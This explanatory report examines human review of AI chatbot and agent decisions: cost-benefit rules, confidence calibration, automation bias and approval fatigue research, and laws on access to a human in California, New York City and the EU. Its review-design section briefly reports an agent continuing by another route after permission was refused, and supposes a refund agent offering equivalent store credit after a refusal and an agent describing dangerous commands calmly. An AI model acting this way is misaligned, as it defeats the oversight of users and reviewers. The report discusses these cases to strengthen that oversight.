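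An agent's purchase can cost the user more than the initial payment. A free trial passes any spending cap because it costs nothing at signup, but then it renews at $40 a month. An agent can also spend a permitted $150 on a plane ticket for the wrong date, and the user may have to buy another at the last minute for $600. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". A user can authorise spending by setting a limit, but whether a ticket is the right one depends on the user's plans, so the payment service should ask the user before it pays for expensive or irreversible purchases.

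## Human review of flagged answers and decisions

Asking the user to confirm an expensive purchase is one form of human review. A deployer's employees can also review an answer or action before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or take over the conversation.

Approval means that an employee reviews an action before it happens, such as a refund above the imaginary shop's $200 limit. An employee can also review a flagged answer before the customer sees it. Approval can prevent a loss, but it makes the customer wait.

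In sampling, an employee reads some of the answers that customers have already received. This cannot prevent a false statement, but a quick correction may reach the customer before they act on it. Sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the chatbot is wrong. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), people review a customer-support agent's real conversations after a successful test, and the target is a critical error in fewer than 5% of the segments they read.

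In a handoff, an employee takes over the conversation and answers the customer. The same study tracks how often this happens, because a chatbot can lower its error rate simply by handing off more questions, which leaves the company with a long queue for employees to answer.

Some laws require access to a person whatever it costs. Elsewhere the deployer has to decide which cases deserve an employee's time.

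### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an answer or action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one goes ahead, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the deployer pays R and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, because some errors get past the reviewer. The review is worthwhile if

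R + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × c > R

Suppose the shop's agent wants to pay a $90 refund. About 2% of its refunds are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. A review takes three minutes, which costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. The expected saving is 0.02 × $90 × 0.7 = $1.26, which is less than the review costs, so the shop should pay without one. The saving exceeds the cost for refunds above about $107, so the shop's $200 limit for automatic refunds is rather generous. If the warehouse has no record of the returned goods, the refund is much more likely to be wrong, and even a $10 refund may be worth reviewing.

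Credit decisions involve larger losses, and the case for review depends on whose losses the deployer counts. Suppose software decides loan applications and is wrong 3% of the time, an underwriter would catch half of its errors, and each review costs $30. A wrongly approved loan costs the lender $4,000, so reviewing an approval saves $60 on average. A wrongly refused loan costs the lender only $500 in lost profit, so reviewing a refusal saves it $7.50. But the refused applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate and lose $5,000. Counting that loss raises the expected saving from reviewing a refusal to $82.50. A lender that counted only its own losses would review approvals but not refusals.

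In a case study of credit lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG argues that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This fits the rule if the software is more likely to be wrong in those cases and the underwriter can get information the software didn't have.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together. The chance of an error is one in 1,000, but the harm would be equivalent to $200,000. A pharmacist who catches 80% of such errors saves an average of $160 per review, and the ten minutes it takes cost about $10. An employee without medical training might catch 2% of them, so each review would save an average of $4, cost $5 and give false reassurance.

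*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation in time instead of money. If checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, a full check that finds every error saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. If the checker finds only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.4%. The paper also tested AI reviewers on drafts with planted errors. With a single lookup, they caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as they would have caught by checking a random line. If that holds for people, an employee with little time should check the riskiest claim first, usually a date or an amount.

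The rule doesn't account for the time customers wait while an answer is in the queue, or for reviewers sometimes "correcting" answers that were right. A deployer can add both to R.

### Why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide

The rule needs a value of p for each case. An obvious way to get one is to prompt the model for a confidence score. If the chatbot gives a score of 99% for its answer that the customer can return the coat, p would be 1%.

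That is only safe if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. Models have often learned to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews research relevant to company chatbots, points out that right and wrong answers can sound equally fluent and confident.

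Inaccurate error estimates lead to bad routing decisions. In the loan example, an estimated error probability of 1% makes reviewing an approval worth $20, less than the $30 it costs. If the model is wrong in 10% of the cases where it outputs that estimate, the review is worth $200.

A deployer can calibrate a chatbot's stated confidence itself. It takes several thousand past answers that people have checked, groups them by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. If 8% of the "99% sure" answers were wrong, it uses 8% as the error rate for that group, not 1%. It has to repeat this when it changes the model, the prompt or the documents.

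Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not help decide which answers to review. A chatbot that gave every answer a confidence score of 98% and was wrong 2% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't separate risky answers from safe ones. The shop's groundedness check separates them fairly well, since about 25% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 2% of all answers.

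### Reviewing 650 flags a day

The groundedness check flags 650 answers a day, of which 160 are wrong. The earlier examples allowed one minute per flag, which is enough to read a short answer but probably not to open the order and both returns pages as well. At three minutes each, reviewing the flags takes 32.5 staff hours a day, or just over four full shifts, and costs $975.

If the reviewers catch 70% of the 160 real errors, they stop 112 and approve 48. The check misses another 40, so 88 of the original 200 wrong answers still reach customers. At an average loss of $10 per wrong answer, the reviewers prevent $1,120 of losses, only slightly more than they cost.

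If the shop replaced all 650 flagged answers with the prepared reply and its links, only 40 wrong answers would reach customers, and no staff time would be needed. Compared with that, human review lets up to 490 more correct answers through, but also 48 more wrong ones. Review is worthwhile when a customer badly needs a specific answer, but much less so when a link to the returns page would do.

Suppose a sale brings in more questions while staff hours stay the same. In the table, reviewers keep up by spending less time on each flag. The table's lower catch rates are invented.

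| Answers per day | Flags | Time per flag | Real errors caught | Errors stopped | Errors reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 650 | 3 minutes | 70% | 112 | 88 |
| 15,000 | 975 | 2 minutes | 55% | 132 | 168 |
| 20,000 | 1,300 | 1.5 minutes | 40% | 128 | 272 |

In the last row, the reviewers process 325 more flags than in the row above but stop slightly fewer errors. If they kept to three minutes per flag, the backlog at 20,000 answers would grow by 650 flags a day. After four days, a newly flagged answer would wait four days for review, and by then some customers would have missed the 14-day limit they were asking about.

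A better response is to keep the review time per flag fixed and limit the number of flags reviewed. The shop could review the 650 flags with the highest expected savings and send the prepared reply for the rest. If the real errors were split evenly between the two groups, 128 would reach customers instead of 272.

Reviewers should also spend some of their time on answers that the check did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff looked only at cases flagged by AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 21 if it flagged all of them. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, the numbers rose to 25 and 27. The combined system was more sensitive to reviewers' failures to correct flagged errors, because nobody looked at a flagged case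 again. For the same reason, the shop could have a second employee check a sample of the approved answers.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Psychologists first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a well-known later example from medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

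More recent experiments mostly use chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting wrong answer on some problems. These participants consulted it on just over half the problems and usually accepted its answer. Access also made them more confident, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

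Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, which their chatbot almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, they declined 44% of the time when no AI was available, but only 3% of the time when they could consult it. This is worrying for human review, because a reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right needs to admit it.

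Neither experiment asked people to act as reviewers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants could see the table as they checked. They were good at spotting a wrong digit and reasonably good at spotting a figure from the wrong year. They did badly when the figure was in the table but the rules at the bottom of the screen excluded it. The coat answer is the same kind of error, since only the rule for sale items makes it wrong.

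Professional training helps less than hoped. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the averages below.

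| Study | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning problems | 45.8% | 71.0% when the AI was right, 31.5% when it was wrong | 79.8% of the times people asked for it |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, film details (second experiment, no money at stake) | 28% | 10%, with advice that was almost always wrong | Not reported separately |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | Not tested | 66 to 68% | 18% for wrong digits, 69% for errors about the rules |
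| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Not tested | 84.9% with correct advice, 73.3% with errors in half the cases | Not reported separately |

People don't always defer to AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with AI advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own jobs, while many of the others used paid online participants, who had little reason to take care. A 70% catch rate is therefore plausible for trained staff with the returns policy on screen, but the shop should measure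 it.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed too. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per problem, accuracy without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed wrong advice about as often as before. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who spent more time on the whole task missed fewer errors after adjustment for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. Rushed reviewers probably do worse, but these results are not enough to work out the exact fall in the shop's table.

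### Approval fatigue

Reviewing actions can be even harder than reviewing answers, because nearly every request is harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

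Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. That gap is very large, even allowing for the fact that Anthropic was promoting the check and that the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects.

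At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop's reviewers would stop 22 of the 160 flagged errors, and each $1.50 review would save about 33 cents. They should catch more, because they know that about one flagged answer in four is wrong. An employee approving refunds is in much the same position as the testers. If 98% of the requests are legitimate, clicking "approve" is nearly always right and quickly becomes a habit.

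*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the approval request had shown a command without making its effect clear; some reports involved both. An approval request for a refund would have the second problem if it showed the order number and amount but not that the money was going to a different card from the one that paid.

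The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can work without asking, cut permission requests by 84%. For refunds, spending caps also reduce requests by letting small, ordinary payments through without review.

Another option is to ask a reviewer to approve a whole plan rather than each action. For example, if a courier loses a van full of parcels, an employee could review one list of 40 refunds and its total instead of clicking "approve" 40 times. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure safety, because they may reject a plan when they want something different.

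### Blame without power

Critics object that human review often protects the company more than the customer, because it gives the company an employee to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A literal example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about inattention, a well-known result of watching a machine that usually works.

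A reviewer at the shop could end up in a similar position. If the shop allows 90 seconds per flag and the screen shows only the general returns page, the reviewer may approve the wrong answer about the coat, and the log will record the reviewer's name next to it. The shop normally remains liable to the customer for its employee's mistake, but the employee may lose a bonus or a job over an error that was almost impossible to catch with the time and information available.

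There is evidence that simply adding a human reviewer doesn't work. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed for fairness. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) proposed testing whether human oversight prevents harm, and not relying on it where it fails. This standard is sensible and partly answers the objection, because a company that tests its review process can no longer assume that a mistake was the reviewer's fault.

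The results of human review also depend on how the deployer sets up the work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and the deployer controls all three.

### Designing the review

Reviewers need to see evidence, and the kind they see affects how fast they work and how many errors they miss. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. People with the passages were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed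 more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may still be best.

Other research has also found that explanations can persuade people without informing them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People use source material when it is easy to reach. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim.

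Irons and colleagues selected their passages by similarity to the AI's answer. For the coat, that method would favour the general returns rule, so the shop's screen should also search with the customer's question and show the order record. Omissions are as hard for reviewers to catch as they are for software. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal documents, points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. For returns, a short checklist, starting with whether the item was on sale, would avoid most of that work.

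Some systems make reviewers give their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. The shop's reviewer would read the question and the policy, choose "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and only then see the draft. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three similar measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Such measures can also make people reject good advice along with bad, and they don't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced it. Because this method takes longer, it suits loan refusals and medical questions better than 650 flags a day.

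A rating from outside the model can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on scores from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effects of the two pieces of information, but the traffic-light rating is close to what a groundedness score could provide.

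Inserting known errors into the queue lets a deployer measure c, the catch rate in the routing rule. If the shop plants 100 wrong answers over a few weeks and reviewers catch 70, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. The software has to remove the planted answers after review so that none reaches a customer. No study seems to have tested whether planting errors also makes reviewers more alert. Beck and colleagues began the task with three wrong figures without telling participants about the errors, and later performance did not change.

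Feedback may help reviewers catch more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave told one group after each problem whether their answer was right and paid them for correct answers. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. The payments alone probably don't explain the difference, since a bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Because the shop knows which planted answers are wrong, it can tell reviewers immediately when they have missed one.

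Reviewers should also be able to reject an answer with a single click and leave another employee to write the replacement. Beck and colleagues found that people marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the right one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. At the shop, however, approving a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

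No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of giving reviewers real power to refuse, but a refusal can fail. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on by another route. Similarly, if a reviewer refuses a $180 refund, a refund agent could offer the customer $180 in store credit instead. The payment service should therefore attach the refusal to the customer's claim and block anything equivalent until an employee reopens the case.

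*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, adds some practical rules. An approval request should show the software's own warning before the agent's description, because the agent can describe a dangerous command in calm terms. While the software is running, it should never answer a request itself, so a refund that nobody has reviewed stays unpaid. On a locked phone, a notification should let the employee refuse but not approve. Managers also have to leave refused and escalated cases out of any speed target, because otherwise the quickest way for an employee to meet the target is to approve everything.

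## Laws that require access to a person or a human decision

A deployer can usually decide where human review is worthwhile, but some laws require human involvement. They impose three different duties: letting a customer reach a person, having a person make or reconsider certain decisions, and designing a system so that people can oversee it. A company can meet one duty and still breach another. For example, a bank might have staff answer every call within a minute but give them no power to change a loan refusal.

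### California's 15-minute rule

California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, concerns access to a person. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. At $90 an order, the imaginary shop would need about 15,200 orders a day to reach that figure. During its business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. The software can meet this requirement by responding to a commonly understood command, such as "agent".

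The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After an employee answers, the company must also try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are largely or wholly exempt.

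The law also forbids covered companies from presenting a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the company must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial. A chatbot like BMW Toronto's Quinn, which a customer mistook for an employee, would need that disclosure.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If 100 customers asked for a person and did not get one, and each case counted as a violation, the maximum would be $995,000, but the law has no rule for counting violations. A company meets the good-faith standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

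The headline of Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) therefore overstates the law with the phrase "demand a human agent". A customer can ask for one but may get an appointment for the next day, and they can't sue under this law if nobody calls.

### Objections to the earlier drafts

The original bill was much stricter. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), announced it in January with a five-minute limit. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals.

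The five-minute version's rigidity was a serious problem. If a company has 20 employees and each request takes ten minutes, they can handle 30 requests in 15 minutes. When a storm cancels deliveries and 300 customers ask for a person at once, the company will miss any short deadline for most of them. But the same employees can handle 1,200 requests in a ten-hour day, so allowing appointments largely solves the problem.

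A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) complained in April that the bill covered free services, left residency unclear and seemed to require telephone support. Legislators addressed much of this in the final law, which excludes services with a free option, uses the customer's account address to determine residence, and doesn't require a company to start a telephone line if it offers another prompt way to reach a person. The address rule creates a new uncertainty because the law refers to prospective customers, who may not have an account yet.

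In May, CalChamber also asked how the Attorney General would measure a good-faith effort. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which tracks the successive drafts, shows that legislators removed a required complaints process and the Attorney General's power to adopt detailed regulations. Without those regulations, prosecutors and courts will have to work out the standard case by case.

In its June letter, also from CalChamber, the coalition asked legislators to let automated systems try to solve a customer's problem before the customer could reach a person. The final law has no such condition, but it does not stop a chatbot from offering help while the customer waits.

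InternetWorks, an industry group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), argued that time limits would push employees to work fast instead of solving problems. This is plausible, since the law has no measure of whether the employee solved anything. The committee's analysis also cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get immediate help from an AI assistant. Only about 13% of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more, so many customers may give up before the 15 minutes are over.

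### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on October 20, 2026. The city called it the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*), although Newsom had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The proposal is broader than AB 1609 in some ways. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, and to any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old telephone menus.

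Companies would have to disclose the automation at the start. Access to a person would not be strictly mandatory. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the city would presume a violation if a company offered no route to a person, but the company could try to rebut that presumption. An acceptable route would be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative such as an email address or a callback.

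The draft would also make it a deceptive and unconscionable practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly send people to useless menus or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. This goes further than AB 1609, which doesn't regulate the quality of a chatbot's answers.

At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number is a useful check on the first. Suppose the imaginary shop's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and 1,700 end without an employee, which looks like a success rate of 85%. If 300 of those customers come back within 72 hours with the same problem, the rate is at most 70%. As Brinsa points out, the count still misses customers who gave up and did not come back.

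Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 from the third violation, and companies would owe restitution to the customers they harmed. The proposal is not yet in force, with a hearing scheduled for November 19 and comments open until December 18, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Companies would then get a transition period. A separate pending bill, the POWER Act, would let customers sue businesses directly under the city's consumer laws.

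### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Reaching an employee doesn't help a refused borrower much if the employee can only repeat the software's decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the decision itself by giving people the right not to be subject to one that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

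A company can automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often leads to a human reconsidering a refusal afterwards rather than making every decision in advance.

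The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. A bank had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy.

SCHUFA had not refused the loan, so the court had to determine whether producing a score could be a "decision". It held that producing a score can be one if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank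 usually can't explain how the agency produced the score.

The ruling makes it risky for a company to label its software's output a "recommendation" and assume that Article 22 no longer applies. But the judges didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow the output to count as "drawing strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, since a careful reviewer will also agree most of the time with software that is usually right. The case also involved two separate companies. When one company both runs the software and makes the decision, the more direct issue is whether its employee was really involved.

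### When human involvement is real

European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human review of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic.

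California has put its test into a regulation. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making that apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, including those with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business escapes them if a person

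- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output,
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

All three conditions are necessary. An experienced underwriter who can overturn a refusal but never opens the application fails the second condition. A junior employee who studies every page but can approve a loan only if the software permits it fails the third.

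A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. "Significant decisions" are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care.

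The privacy act covers lending only in part, because it exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The exemption covers most of what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan. Many applicants who are refused will have to rely instead on federal credit law, which entitles them to the specific reasons for the refusal but not to a human decision.

Neither the European nor the Californian test requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the software's mistakes. A reviewer who reads the whole file and has full authority meets the legal test even if automation bias leads them to accept most of those mistakes.

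### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs the system. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes software used to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The provider, usually the developer, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

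A reviewer's screen with only an "accept" button would fail this standard, but one that showed the evidence beside an "override" button might pass even if the employee never used the button or the evidence. Article 26 therefore requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under EU amendments agreed in 2026, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not high-risk, so Article 14 will not apply to it. However, since August 2026, Article 50 has required the chatbot's provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

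### Four cases

The table applies the duties to four cases. The entries in the first column hold if the company is large enough for AB 1609 to apply and the customer lives in California.

| Case | Must the customer be able to reach a person? | Must a person take or reconsider the decision? | Must the design allow oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a $90 refund | Yes | Probably not | No |
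| Software refuses a personal loan | Yes, at least for existing customers | Yes in the EU, often not in California | Yes in the EU, from December 2027 |
| A chatbot gives the wrong opening time | Yes, on request | No, because there is no decision | No |
| An employee signs an insurance denial without reading the file | Yes | Yes in the EU if the effect is significant; in California it depends on the insurance | In the EU, for some life and health insurance |

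Losing a $90 refund rarely affects someone as seriously as losing access to credit, but being refused a refund for a $6,000 holiday might. A European travel company therefore shouldn't assume that refunds always fall outside Article 22. AB 1609 lets the customer ask for an employee, but it doesn't require that employee to have the power to pay the refund. Brinsa criticizes companies for staffing "the dead end" with employees who lack such power.

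This matters because chatbots seem to help least with money disputes. In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which New York City cites in its proposal, customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Current chatbots are much more capable, but they still can't reverse a charge unless the deployer lets them.

The loan refusal triggers the most duties. In addition to Article 22, the EU's new consumer credit directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention when the credit assessment "involves" automated processing. This right applies even if a person also took part, so a lender covered by the directive gains little by arguing that an employee looked at the score. The borrower can ask for an explanation and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Countries had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026.

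If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening time, the customer has a right to reach a person but no reason to do so, because the answer looks fine. A single mistake like this probably wouldn't violate New York City's draft rule, which targets repeated failures.

The insurance case resembles a practice ProPublica reported in 2023. Doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Under the European guidelines, such a signature is a token gesture, so the law would treat the denial as fully automated. The signature would also fail California's test of human involvement. But the state's automated-decision rules don't list insurance as a category, so they would apply only if the denial also counted as a denial of health care. A more specific California law, SB 1120, fills much of this gap by requiring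 a licensed professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's history and circumstances.

Article 14 might not apply to the case, because the AI Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing, not the handling of ordinary claims. If the software had helped the insurer reject an application for health insurance, Article 14 would govern its design, but the employee's failure to read the file would still fall mainly under Article 26 and the GDPR.

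### Compliance and claims over wrong statements

Most of these duties therefore don't apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot unless its deployer also uses it for something like screening borrowers. The deployer can still be liable for what the chatbot tells customers. AB 1609 expressly leaves a company's duties under other laws in place, so a company that connects every customer to a person within a minute can still be liable for a false answer about returns. AB 316 separately prevents the company from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

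New York City's draft rule would similarly establish that using or relying on technology is no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces. The city's existing consumer law bans deceptive practices, so the city can act on chatbots' statements without waiting for the new rule. It has sued the car-shopping site CarGurus, partly over a chatbot it considers misleading.

Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows why access to a person is weak protection. He phoned an employee on the same day he used the chatbot, and the airline still lost the dispute. A handoff to an employee can protect a customer from a false answer if it happens before the customer acts and the employee can see what the chatbot said.

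## Precautions and warnings as a defence in the OpenAI and Google cases

A chatbot's false statement can also harm a person who never used the chatbot. If the person it is about sues for defamation, the company may argue that it worked hard to prevent such errors and warned its users about them. This defence succeeded for OpenAI in the US state of Georgia in 2025. Google had much less success with similar arguments in Munich a year later.

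### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and couldn't read it. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement.

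The real complaint was about something else. Riehl had a copy of it and sat on the foundation's board, and within an hour and a half he knew the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case and gave no detailed explanation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. In May 2025, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

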